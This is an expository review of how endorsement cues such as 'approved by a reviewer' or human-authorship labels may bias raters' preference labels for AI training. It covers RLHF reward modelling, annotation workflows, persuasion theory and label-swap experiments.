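# Human Endorsement Cues and Bias in AI Preference Labels

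## Preference labels and the cues raters can see

A preference label is a recorded judgment of which of two AI outputs is better. Companies that build chatbots collect very large numbers of these labels, mostly from paid workers called raters, labelers or annotators, and train their models to produce the kind of output raters choose. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data.

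Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about recovering a rental deposit. Both look sound. The second is marked "approved by a reviewer", and the rater picks it. The dataset records this preference, but not whether the rater found the answer better on reading it or simply trusted the reviewer.

This section covers whether raters judge an output differently when they learn that a human wrote or approved it, why they would, and how much of the difference survives in a model trained on their labels. Nobody appears to have tested all of this in one experiment, by showing raters an approval mark while they give preference labels and then training a model on those labels. The evidence has to come from studies that each test one step. The first step is whether signs of human authorship or approval reach raters at all, which is largely a matter of record.

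### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave an early and unusually full account of it. The OpenAI team wanted a language model that wrote good short summaries of Reddit posts, and used a repeatable three-step process.

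1. The researchers drew several summaries of each post from different sources and sent them in pairs to labelers, who marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other.
2. They trained a reward model on those choices. This is a language model with an extra output layer, so that it takes in a post and a summary and gives back a single number, the summary's score.
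3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarising model until its summaries scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they had started with.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preference labels to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, they did so 43% of the time. The public dataset behind this work contains 64,832 comparisons, which is few for an effect of that size and suggests that whatever influences raters' choices can greatly affect the resulting model.

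The second step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for outputs A and B, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73 of being preferred. Equal scores give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. The difference is also the log-odds that A is preferred. In this example, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is roughly 1.

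Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' labels. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Either label shifts the scores towards the chosen output, but a label for B, the less likely choice, shifts them about 2.7 times as much. The standard formula has no term for other influences on the rater, such as a badge on the screen, so training attributes their effects to the text. Researchers can add a term for the badge.

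Some developers train the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model. They usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same labels that a reward model would. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available in each round and also used the latest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove a bias in the labels. It may also make the bias harder to find because, as Zhao (2026) points out in the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, DPO leaves no separate reward model to audit.

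### What counts as an endorsement cue

An endorsement cue is any sign, separate from an output's content, that a human wrote or approved it. An *authorship cue*, such as a byline or an "expert answer" tag, attributes the writing to a human. An *approval cue* indicates that a human checked, chose or accepted the output, whoever or whatever produced it. Examples include the badge on the deposit answer, a tally of earlier votes, and a note that the previous rater picked this answer. A text can have human authorship or human approval without the other, since people often approve machine-written text and plenty of human writing has nobody's approval. There is no reason to assume that raters give the two cues equal weight.

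Neither is a feature of the text. Length, formatting and tone also sway raters, and these influences are much better known. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models. One test for separating the two kinds of influence is whether the cue would remain if the answer were pasted into a blank document, as its length and bullet points would but the badge would not. By this test, the "authority bias" in Zhao's catalogue belongs to the text despite its name, because it is a preference for confident or formal prose. A typing error that leads a rater to guess that a person wrote the answer also belongs to the text. The guess may well affect the label, but a reward model can detect the same error.

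### Review by a second worker

Annotation projects often have a second person check the work. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset annotated for NVIDIA by about 200 raters in the United States, and reports that every annotation received at least two human reviews in addition to automated checks. The raters scored individual answers on several qualities rather than choosing between two answers.

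Companies that supply such labour and software describe this arrangement in their manuals. Scale AI, a large vendor of training data, offers a pipeline with one "attempt" stage and one review stage. The reviewer can accept or reject the first worker's response but cannot edit it, and a rejected task goes back for another attempt. In a related Scale AI product, the reviewer can also fix the work, according to the help page *Add Review Levels*. HumanSignal, which makes the labelling tool Label Studio, warns reviewers that when there is only one layer of review, a task they approve goes straight into production, so their mistakes can lead to larger problems.

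In this kind of workflow, the second worker can hardly avoid seeing the first worker's decision, because the job is to review it. In a comparison task, the reviewer sees one answer already marked as the winner. That mark is an approval cue, even though nobody designed it as one. Accepting the decision is also easier than rejecting it, at least where a rejection sends the task through the workflow again.

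It is much less clear how often preference labels pass through such a stage, because the manuals describe general-purpose workflows. On Llama 2, *Decoding Alignment* quotes Meta's account of content managers who reviewed annotations and approved the ones the company would use. It takes this account to refer to the example answers Meta used for fine-tuning, and finds it unclear whether the preference data went through the same check. The largest firms do have different grades of rater. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a repost of newspaper reporting on the people who rate Google's AI, gives starting pay at the contractor GlobalLogic as $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", but this difference in pay does not show that either grade sees the other's verdicts.

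The best-documented recent collection, also for NVIDIA, worked differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the researchers averaged the three judgments that agreed most. The guidelines told annotators that both responses came from AI models, so a rater who followed them had no human author to defer to and, working independently, no colleague's choice to copy. This matters for the size of the problem because Lambert counts this dataset and its predecessor as the largest recent sets of human preferences released. At least one major project collected preference labels without endorsement cues, so the cues are evidently not necessary.

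### Human-written references and earlier opinions

Comparisons between human and machine text have been part of RLHF from early on. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues sent to labelers included ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. About half of the labels behind the team's first reward model (5,404) compared one of these reference summaries with a model's summary, and the rest (5,386) compared two summaries from the same model. The researchers kept including human-model pairs in later batches, partly to check whether the labelers' standards were drifting.

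Labelers probably compared the human and machine summaries without being told who wrote them. There is no sign that the screen identified the human summary, which would have been a clear authorship cue. In the excerpt they published from their instructions, the researchers ask labelers to consider whether a summary captures the essence of the post, reads clearly, is accurate, serves the post's purpose, is concise and matches its style. The excerpt contains nothing about who wrote the summaries. The study therefore documents the pairing of human with machine text but not an authorship cue, which a careless interface could add.

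These labelers did learn other people's opinions through training and a shared chat room. During training they labelled a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they were told immediately afterwards which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Later, labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room. The training feedback was meant to teach a standard, and it came after the labeler had chosen, so it could not sway that particular label. The chat room is more ambiguous, because a labeler who read there that two colleagues favoured summary A before labelling the pair would have seen an approval cue.

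Discussion may raise agreement between raters. In the paper, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. People who discuss a comparison exchange reasons, and a good reason should change a mind, so the gap should not be attributed entirely to deference. Labels given after discussion are still not independent readings of the text, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish persuasion from deference.

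The approval cue is clearest in datasets built from online forums rather than through rating tasks. Wang and colleagues name two older examples, Stanford Human Preferences and a Stack Exchange set. Both datasets take their labels from the votes of forum users, who can normally see a post's running score next to it when they decide how to vote.

### Edited answers and ranking by rule

The published cases of human editing are not examples of endorsement cues, although editing looks like the most obvious source of them. When Meta collected preferences for Llama 3, annotators first ranked two responses. For some prompts, they then improved the winner, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Meta then trained the reward model on the order edited > chosen > rejected.

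That order contains three pairwise preferences, but the annotator made only one of the comparisons, between the chosen response and the rejected one. The other two preferences are assigned by rule. The rule is a reasonable default, since an annotator who takes the trouble to edit a response presumably believes the result is better. But no rater was asked to compare the edited version with the original, so no rater could report that the edit had made it worse, and the edited version's higher rank doesn't show a rater deferring to a human edit.

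A companion dataset to HelpSteer3-Preference works in a similar way. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators comment on model responses. They gave the three sets of comments that agreed most with one another to a separate pool of editors, who were to revise the responses accordingly. Some editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers paired these "bad" edits with later ones that followed the comments, and labelled the later ones as preferred. They also paired good edits with the unedited originals and labelled the edits as preferred. Again, the label records whether an editor followed the procedure, and no rater compared the two texts.

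The editors who overrode the comments had seen opinions from up to three people. When the research team examined a sample of the disagreements, it sided with the commenters much more often, and it suspected that editors were avoiding comments that would have required a lot of rewriting. So people don't always follow a human opinion they can see, especially when following it takes effort. A rater choosing between two finished answers is in nearly the opposite position, since going along with the badge is the easy option.

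Cues and rules also need different fixes. If a badge sways raters, the developer can hide it, as in blind rating. Hiding information from raters doesn't fix a rule, which can teach a model any habit the editors share. In the HelpSteer3 editing data, editors lengthened coding answers by an average of 782 characters, from about 2,240 to about 3,030, probably by adding comments and handling extra cases. A rule that always ranked such edits above their originals would reward longer code, whether or not raters shown both versions would have preferred it.

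### How little is public about the rater's screen

The documented practices are therefore stronger evidence that raters could have seen endorsement cues than that they did. Confirming that they did would require screenshots, or at least a description of what appeared next to each answer, and developers rarely publish either. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He adds that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as depending partly on the state of the interface, including what information it gave the person, and finds that current RLHF methods often fail to model such context.

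The finished data may not show what raters could see, either. Scale AI's format for delivering RLHF tasks gives every response an identifier for the model that produced it and includes any rewrite by a worker among the response's annotations. A customer can therefore tell afterwards which text a human helped write. But the identifier would be in the file whether or not the rater's screen displayed it when the rater chose.

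## The peripheral route to persuasion and how it is measured

If the rater sees the approval badge, whether it changes their choice is a question about persuasion. Social psychologists were studying similar questions decades before anyone trained a chatbot. In their experiments, a person receives a message, learns who stands behind it and then reports an opinion. By the 1970s the results were inconsistent. An expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference, as Petty and Cacioppo recount in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Their elaboration likelihood model was meant to explain when each of these happens, and it gives a detailed account of why a rater might defer to a human endorsement. But they built it on experiments with students who read or heard arguments, so applying it to raters is an inference.

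### Motivation, ability and elaboration

Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the substance of a message before judging it. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct opinions but can't scrutinise everything, so they ration their attention. How much attention a message gets depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the issue affects the person, when the person feels responsible for the verdict, or when the person enjoys thinking. Ability depends on things like knowledge of the topic, the clarity of the text and freedom from distraction. Careful reading takes both, so someone who doesn't care about a question or can't follow the answer may rely on the author's credentials instead.

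When elaboration is high, opinions mostly follow the quality of the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When it is low, people take the peripheral route, where simple cues count for more, such as who the source is or how many arguments there are. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and the model's main claim about them is that the less a person scrutinises the content, the greater the relative weight of the cues.

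The peripheral route can still involve a fair amount of thought. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a student who hasn't learned the material for a multiple-choice exam and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer. The student is thinking about exams in general, not the question. A rater who picks the badged answer because the company's reviewers are usually careful is similarly relying on a general rule instead of evaluating the answer.

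Opinions formed by the peripheral route should also fade sooner and give way more easily to counterarguments. This makes them less worrying in advertising, but it doesn't help with preference labels, because a label records the rater's opinion at the moment of choice and stays in the dataset even if the rater would choose differently an hour later.

### Four ways a badge can work

Petty and Cacioppo don't treat cues as a fixed class of things. The same feature can affect a judgment in different ways depending on the reader and the situation. An approval badge on the rental-deposit answer could work in at least four:

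- It can be a simple cue. The rater takes approval as a sign of quality and chooses without weighing the advice.
- It can be an argument, which in this model means any information that bears on the merits. If the rater knows that the reviewer is a housing lawyer, the approval is evidence that the answer has the legal deadlines right.
- It can bias the rater's thinking. The rater reads both answers closely but looks for merits in the badged one, and gives its vaguer sentences the benefit of the doubt.
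- It can change how much the rater thinks. A rater who assumes that somebody has already checked the answer may skim it. The badge could also have the opposite effect, by making the answer seem worth reading properly.

The label alone can't show which of the four explanations applies. If the badge raises the share of raters who choose an answer from 50% to 60%, all four fit, and they call for different remedies. More time per comparison might help a rater who skims, but would do little for one who reads every line and judges the answer more favourably because of the badge.

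### An experiment on sources, arguments and relevance

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports the experiment that bears most directly on raters. At the University of Missouri, 145 undergraduates listened over headphones to a recorded statement arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The cover story was that the university's new chancellor had collected policy proposals and that the psychology department was having the recordings rated for broadcast quality. The researchers varied three factors independently, giving eight versions of the experiment.

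- *Personal relevance.* The chancellor wanted changes either for the following year, in time to affect the students, or for ten years later.
- *Source expertise.* The recording was based on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school. The speaker was the same man in every case.
- *Argument quality.* Both versions made eight arguments at equal length. The strong version relied on data, for example that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

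The students then reported their own opinion of the exam. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, where zero is roughly average and higher scores mean more support.

| Relevance and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High relevance, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low relevance, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
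| Low relevance, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam could affect, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points on average and the expert source by only 0.1. Among those it could not affect, the arguments raised support by about 0.3 points and the source by about 0.7. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, although the one for the source only just reached the usual threshold (p < .05). Each version had about 18 students, which is few for a result that depends on comparing differences.

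The researchers later surveyed another 18 students, who had heard no recording and averaged −0.18. Only the students who heard strong arguments under high relevance differed significantly from this baseline. So when relevance was low, students favored the proposal clearly more if it came from the commission than if it came from the high-school class, but not clearly more than students who had heard no recording. Some of the gap between the two sources may have come from students marking the proposal down because schoolchildren had written it. A badge might also work this way, by making the answer without one look unchecked.

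The sources also differed far more than the conditions in a rating interface would, where an answer would either be marked "approved by a reviewer" or have no mark. Even so, the more expert source raised the students' rating of the author's qualifications only from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale. Stronger arguments raised it more, from 4.9 to 7.6. People evidently judge a source partly by what it produces, so a rater who says afterwards that the reviewer seemed trustworthy may really be reporting a good opinion of the answer.

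The Carnegie report was an authorship cue, but a later study used something closer to an approval cue. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* summarises a 1983 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed people a magazine advertisement for a fictitious product, endorsed by either a celebrity or an ordinary person. People who expected to soon choose such a product judged it by the quality of the advertisement's claims, while the others judged it mostly by whether a celebrity endorsed it.

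### How researchers measure elaboration

Researchers can't observe elaboration directly, so they infer it, mainly by comparing how well strong and weak versions of a message persuade people. If people read carefully, the strong version should persuade them much more than the weak one. If they don't, the two should be about equally persuasive. The size of the gap is therefore a measure of scrutiny.

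This technique improved on that of Chaiken (1980), who varied the number of arguments instead of their quality. She found that involved people responded more to six arguments than to two, whereas uninvolved people responded to whether the speaker was likable. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number may itself be a cue. The same problem arises in studies of AI outputs, because a longer answer can look better to a rater who hasn't read it.

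Petty and colleagues used a pretest to sort their arguments, calling an argument strong if it mostly drew favourable thoughts and weak if it mostly drew counterarguments. One limitation of the strong–weak gap is that "strong" here means convincing to students who think about the argument, which isn't quite the same as sound. A researcher working with AI outputs could instead plant a factual error in one version of an answer, and a narrow gap between the versions' ratings would then mean that raters were missing the error. With either method, the gap is measured across a group, so it can't show whether a particular rater read a particular answer.

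In thought listing, participants write down what went through their minds, and judges count the favourable and unfavourable thoughts. It is the best of these tools for detecting biased thinking, in which people think as much as usual but their thoughts are skewed towards one side. However, people make the list afterwards, so they may be supplying reasons for a choice they had already made because of the badge. Memory tests can't replace thought listing, because how much students remembered in the 1981 experiment had almost no relation to how far they agreed, even though they remembered more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2).

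The need-for-cognition scale is a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It is cheap, and a company would need to give it to each rater only once. But it measures a general tendency, so it can't show whether a rater thought carefully about a particular comparison. People with high scores also tend to be more intelligent and more open to experience, and any of these traits could explain why they judge differently from people with low scores.

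Involvement manipulations, such as the choice between next year and ten years' time, are better evidence of cause because researchers assign people to them at random. It is less certain what they change. As Petty and colleagues acknowledge, personal relevance may make people more able to think about a message, as well as more willing, because they have a ready framework for thinking about themselves. A Purdue dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, calls past results "somewhat unstable" and argues that involvement should produce even-handed thinking only in people with few existing ideas about the topic. If that is right, raising the stakes for specialist raters could entrench their views as easily as it makes them read more carefully.

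Response time is the easiest measure to collect, since software can log it without interrupting the rater. A rater who takes four seconds cannot have evaluated two long answers, but a long response time is ambiguous, because the rater may be thinking hard, confused, or doing something else. Petty and Cacioppo also distinguish elaboration from effort. They describe a hypothetical text with distracting labels embedded in it, which would be harder to read and would leave people less able to evaluate it.

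### Rival accounts

Chaiken's theory, the heuristic-systematic model, resembles Petty and Cacioppo's. Systematic processing is roughly the central route. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route because it involves applying a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". Petty and Cacioppo count such rules as one peripheral mechanism among several, alongside more primitive mechanisms such as a pleasant association. Chaiken's model also lets both kinds of processing happen at once, so a rater could read closely while the rule biases their reading. Petty and Cacioppo can accommodate this as biased elaboration. A more useful difference for rating work is that a learned rule can be absent or unlearned. On Chaiken's account, raters who have found the firm's reviewers to be careless should ignore the badge.

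Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit these two models with inspiring most of the persuasion research of the time, but propose replacing the two processes with one. In their view, a source's expertise and a statistic in the text are both evidence, and people reason from them in the same way. People infer that a claim is probably true if an expert believes it, just as they infer that test scores would probably rise here if they rose elsewhere. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that sources only looked peripheral because unmotivated people use whatever evidence is easy to process, and experimenters usually described the source briefly at the start, then presented long arguments that were harder to follow.

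This dispute is partly about terminology, since the 1986 version of the elaboration likelihood model already allows a source to serve as an argument. But the objection applies to the 1981 experiment, where a student could take in "Carnegie Commission" at a glance but had to follow eight developed arguments. For a plain badge, the theories predict the same effect, because few kinds of evidence are easier to use. Kruglanski and Thompson's point matters more for detailed endorsements. A paragraph of the reviewer's reasons takes effort to read, so it should sway careful raters more than careless ones, even though it comes from the same human as the badge.

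### The replication record

The largest attempts to replicate the model's findings concern a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris. The researchers recruited people from the top and bottom thirds of the need-for-cognition scale and had them read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam. Both groups found the strong arguments more compelling, but the gap was wider among people who liked thinking. This interaction had a partial eta squared of 0.17, so it accounted for 17% of the variation that the other effects left unexplained.

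Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 2,365 participants at 20 sites as part of Many Labs 3. Strong arguments still beat weak ones, though by much less than in 1983, and the interaction was indistinguishable from zero (p = .72). The project used a six-item version of the scale with a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the original 34 items. The lower reliability would make an effect harder to detect, but the team thought it unlikely to hide one completely with so many participants. The arguments may also have differed too little in strength for the interaction to appear, but then it should have been larger at sites where strong arguments had a bigger advantage. If anything, it was smaller there.

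Petty and Cacioppo pointed to limitations in this replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these limitations and found the interaction with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs one. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested that result with 1,219 participants at nine locations. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure (p < .001), but its effect size (f²) was 0.025, about an eighth of the 1983 effect on the same measure. They didn't find that the revised procedure worked reliably better than the old one, but they still recommend using it, with large samples.

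The interaction is probably real but small, and the 1983 study probably exaggerated it, partly by leaving out everyone in the middle of the scale. This is a reason for caution about the other early experiments, including the one from 1981, which had a similarly modest sample, but it isn't direct evidence against that experiment. The replications varied the quality of the arguments and measured who enjoyed thinking, but they didn't vary the source. They tested whether people who think more respond more to content. They didn't test the claim that matters most for raters, that people who think less respond more to cues.

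### When raters should defer most

Several predictions about when raters will defer more follow from the model, but the experiments above didn't test them on raters.

Fatigue should increase deference because it reduces raters' ability to follow an argument, and probably their motivation to try. A rater should therefore rely on the badge more in the sixth hour of a shift than in the first. Paying raters per comparison should have a similar effect, because extra time spent reading lowers their hourly earnings.

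Hard content should increase deference even among conscientious raters. A rater who is determined to choose the better of two proofs but can't follow either has little besides the badge to go on. Paying raters more wouldn't fix this, but hiring better-qualified ones might.

Low stakes should also increase reliance on peripheral cues. In this respect ordinary rating is much like the ten-year condition in the 1981 experiment, because the person comparing the two answers about rental deposits has no deposit to recover. But raters should read more carefully than those students, who thought they were there to judge sound recordings, if only because judging the content is a rater's job.

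Higher stakes can also make raters defer more. An employer who audits labels gives the rater a reason to agree with the auditor. If the auditor and the reviewer apply the same standards, the reviewer's approval is excellent evidence of what the auditor will accept, so a rater who is thinking very clearly could defer more under a strict audit.

Petty and colleagues suggest that the number of people who share responsibility for evaluating a message also affects how carefully each person reads it. When several annotators judge each pair, as in NVIDIA's project, those who know about the others may read less carefully and therefore rely more on any badge on the screen.

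### A constant bonus or less scrutiny

Which outputs gain from deference depends on how the badge works. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, let *d* be the log-odds that a rater prefers output A to output B when neither has a badge. A positive *d* means that A is the better output in the eyes of someone who reads both. Now put a badge on A. If the badge is a simple cue, it may add a fixed bonus *b*, whatever the quality of the two outputs:

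log-odds of choosing A = d + b

If the badge also makes the rater read less carefully, only a fraction *s* of the difference in quality gets through:

log-odds of choosing A = s·d + b

The cue weight γ is the distance the badge moves the log-odds while the content stays the same, so it is the second expression minus the original *d*:

γ = b − (1 − s)·d

If the badge doesn't affect scrutiny, *s* is 1 and γ equals *b* for every pair. If the badge reduces scrutiny, *s* is below 1 and γ depends on the pair. The badge then helps an output more the worse that output is relative to its rival. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how often raters would choose the badged output if the bonus were 1 and the badge halved their scrutiny.

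| Badged output compared with its rival | No badge | Constant bonus | Bonus and half the scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse (d = −2) | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Equally good (d = 0) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Much better (d = 2) | 88% | 95% | 88% |

When the badge reduces scrutiny, a clearly inferior output's chance of being preferred rises from 12% to 50%. A clearly superior output's chance stays at 88%, because raters notice less of its merit and this cancels the bonus. Without the bonus, the badge would lower the superior output's chance to 73%. A badge that made raters read more closely would have an *s* above 1 and would help good outputs most.

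The 1981 results look more like reduced scrutiny. When relevance was low, the expert source raised support by 0.89 for the weak arguments and by 0.52 for the strong ones, and only the increase for the weak arguments was significant on its own. But the interaction between source and argument quality was not reliable in the full analysis, and with groups this small, the difference between the two increases may be due to chance.

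A better test would need to vary both the badge and the quality of the outputs in the same experiment, and compare the results in log-odds. Percentages are misleading here because even a bonus that is constant in log-odds adds 15 percentage points for the much worse output in the table and only 7 for the much better one. The test would also need pairs of unequal quality. The badge produces 73% in both columns when the two outputs are equally good, so an experiment with only evenly matched pairs could measure the bonus but would miss the loss of scrutiny.

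## What a "written by a human" label does to ratings

Nobody appears to have run such a test with an approval badge, but several teams have run similar experiments with authorship cues. They tell people that a human or an AI wrote a text, then compare the ratings with those the same text gets under a different label or none. The most informative experiments use a label-swap design, in which some people see true labels, some see reversed ones and some see none. Every group rates the same texts, so differences between the groups should come from the labels.

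### Swapping the labels on a pair of texts

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran the experiment closest to preference labelling. They showed pairs of texts, one by a human and the other by ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Depending on the task, the workers chose the more readable version of a Wikipedia introduction, the better summary of a news article, or the paragraph that better supported an argument. Three workers judged each of 600 pairs per task in each condition, for 16,200 judgments in all. No worker could take part in more than one condition of the same task. The table shows how often workers preferred the text that a human really had written.

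| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarisation | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

True labels raised the human text's share by about 15 points on each task, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22 points. On average, the text marked "Human Generated" won about two-thirds of the time, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The paper reports relative changes, so it lists the 16-point gain for rephrasing as 32.9%.

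Workers in the first column's condition had to guess which text was written by a human before choosing between them, so this column isn't quite a label-free baseline. Their guesses were no better than chance on two of the tasks and were right 57% of the time on summaries. They may then have favoured the text they had guessed was human. The comparison between true and swapped labels doesn't have this problem, and it shows the larger and clearer difference.

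Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" plays a part but didn't test this. They doubt that fear of made-up facts explains the results for rephrasing and summaries, partly because they found no such errors in a sample of the AI texts. That isn't a strong argument, because a worker who has heard that chatbots invent things may distrust even an accurate summary.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a smaller effect with a similar design. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. For 30 of these, they had GPT-4 write its own version, then asked 556 people which version matched the style better. People who saw no labels, and no mention of AI anywhere in the task, chose the AI version 55.3% of the time, compared with 47.8% for people who saw true labels and 61.5% for those who saw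 swapped labels. The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 points, compared with 32 to 37 points in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

If the wording of the labels affected the gap, it probably widened it. The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin tested more neutral wordings only on AI raters, so nobody knows how much of the gap among human raters is due to Queneau's reputation.

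Zhu and colleagues may have found a much larger effect because of the workers they recruited and the conditions they set. They accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, a loose requirement meant to attract a varied group, and discarded only answers given in under 20 seconds. A worker in a hurry can choose by label without reading either text. A more conscientious worker who sees the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" may assume that the client wants them taken into account. Both possibilities make the experiment a poor guide to what people privately think of the writing. They matter less for predicting preference labels, since commercial raters can also be in a hurry or try to guess what the client wants.

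### Human labels and bad arguments

In both experiments, people chose between texts of broadly similar quality, so the results can't show whether a label helps weak texts more than strong ones. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) varied both the label and the quality. They had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. One fallacious comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

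On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, and 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label. The human label cut the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. In persuasion experiments by Petty and colleagues, a narrower gap like this was the main sign that people were reading less carefully.

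A ceiling effect is an unlikely alternative explanation. It would mean that the human label raises every rating but sound comments had no room to rise, and a comment rated 3.84 is still more than a point below the maximum. Many people avoid giving top marks, which might shrink an increase for sound comments but should not eliminate it. Nahar and colleagues also reached the same conclusions using a statistical model for ordered categories, which doesn't require the steps on the scale to be equal.

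Reduced scrutiny can still explain the missing increase for sound comments, even though careless readers might be expected to miss merits as well as faults. Spotting a fallacy takes effort, and a sound comment has no fault to spot. If people accept a comment unless something strikes them as wrong, reading less carefully will raise ratings only for bad comments. A bonus for human authorship could also offset any merits readers miss, as it did for the much better output in the illustrative table in the previous section.

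People who saw comments labelled as written by a human, or by a human with AI assistance, also spent less time on them. They took 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign of shallower reading. It may be, but missing the fallacies could also have led people to finish sooner, because someone who has noticed no fallacy has less to think about before giving a rating.

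Leniency is harder to rule out. Readers may have noticed the faulty reasoning and forgiven it because they expect less rigour from a person commenting on the news than from a machine. Asking them to name the flaw would help. A reader who could name it but still gave the comment a 4 would be lenient, while one who couldn't would probably have missed it.

Two other studies fit the idea that readers are more critical of supposed AI text, but they don't settle it. In *Human or machine?*, people assessed and revised translations. They gave AI-labelled translations 12.35 out of 15 on average and human-labelled ones 13.67, and made more corrections under the AI label (7.5 against 6.4). *Label Effects* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that people relied heavily on source labels when judging how far to trust a text. People who look at a label may still read the text, though, and the translation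 results don't show whether the AI label made people more careful or the human label made them less so.

In an experiment reported by The Debrief, a science news site, 433 people rated social media posts on topics such as heart health. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false posts seem more credible, so here it was the AI label that narrowed the gap between the two. Reduced scrutiny is the best single explanation for Nahar and colleagues' results, but AI labels can also weaken people's judgment.

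### Favouring humans or penalising AI

When people prefer a text labelled "human" to one labelled "AI", they may be rewarding the first or marking down the second. A pair with both labels can't show which. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, let *d* be the log-odds of preferring the human-labelled text when neither text has a label. Suppose that a human label adds *h* to its text's score and an AI label takes *a* away. Then

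log-odds of choosing the human-labelled text = d + h + a

A bonus of 0.7 with no penalty gives exactly the same choices as a penalty of 0.7 with no bonus. Blind rating measures *d*, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of *h* + *a*, but neither procedure separates *h* from *a*.

Raters of preference data often know that both answers come from AI, so it matters whether people favour humans or only penalise AI. If they favour humans, labelling one answer "written by an expert" will give it an advantage. If they only penalise AI, the label will help only by exempting that answer from a penalty that would otherwise apply to both.

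Labelling only one text in the pair doesn't fully solve the problem. A rater who sees "human" on one answer may well conclude that a machine wrote the other. Similarly, when warnings about disputed content appear on only some items, the rest seem more credible, according to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

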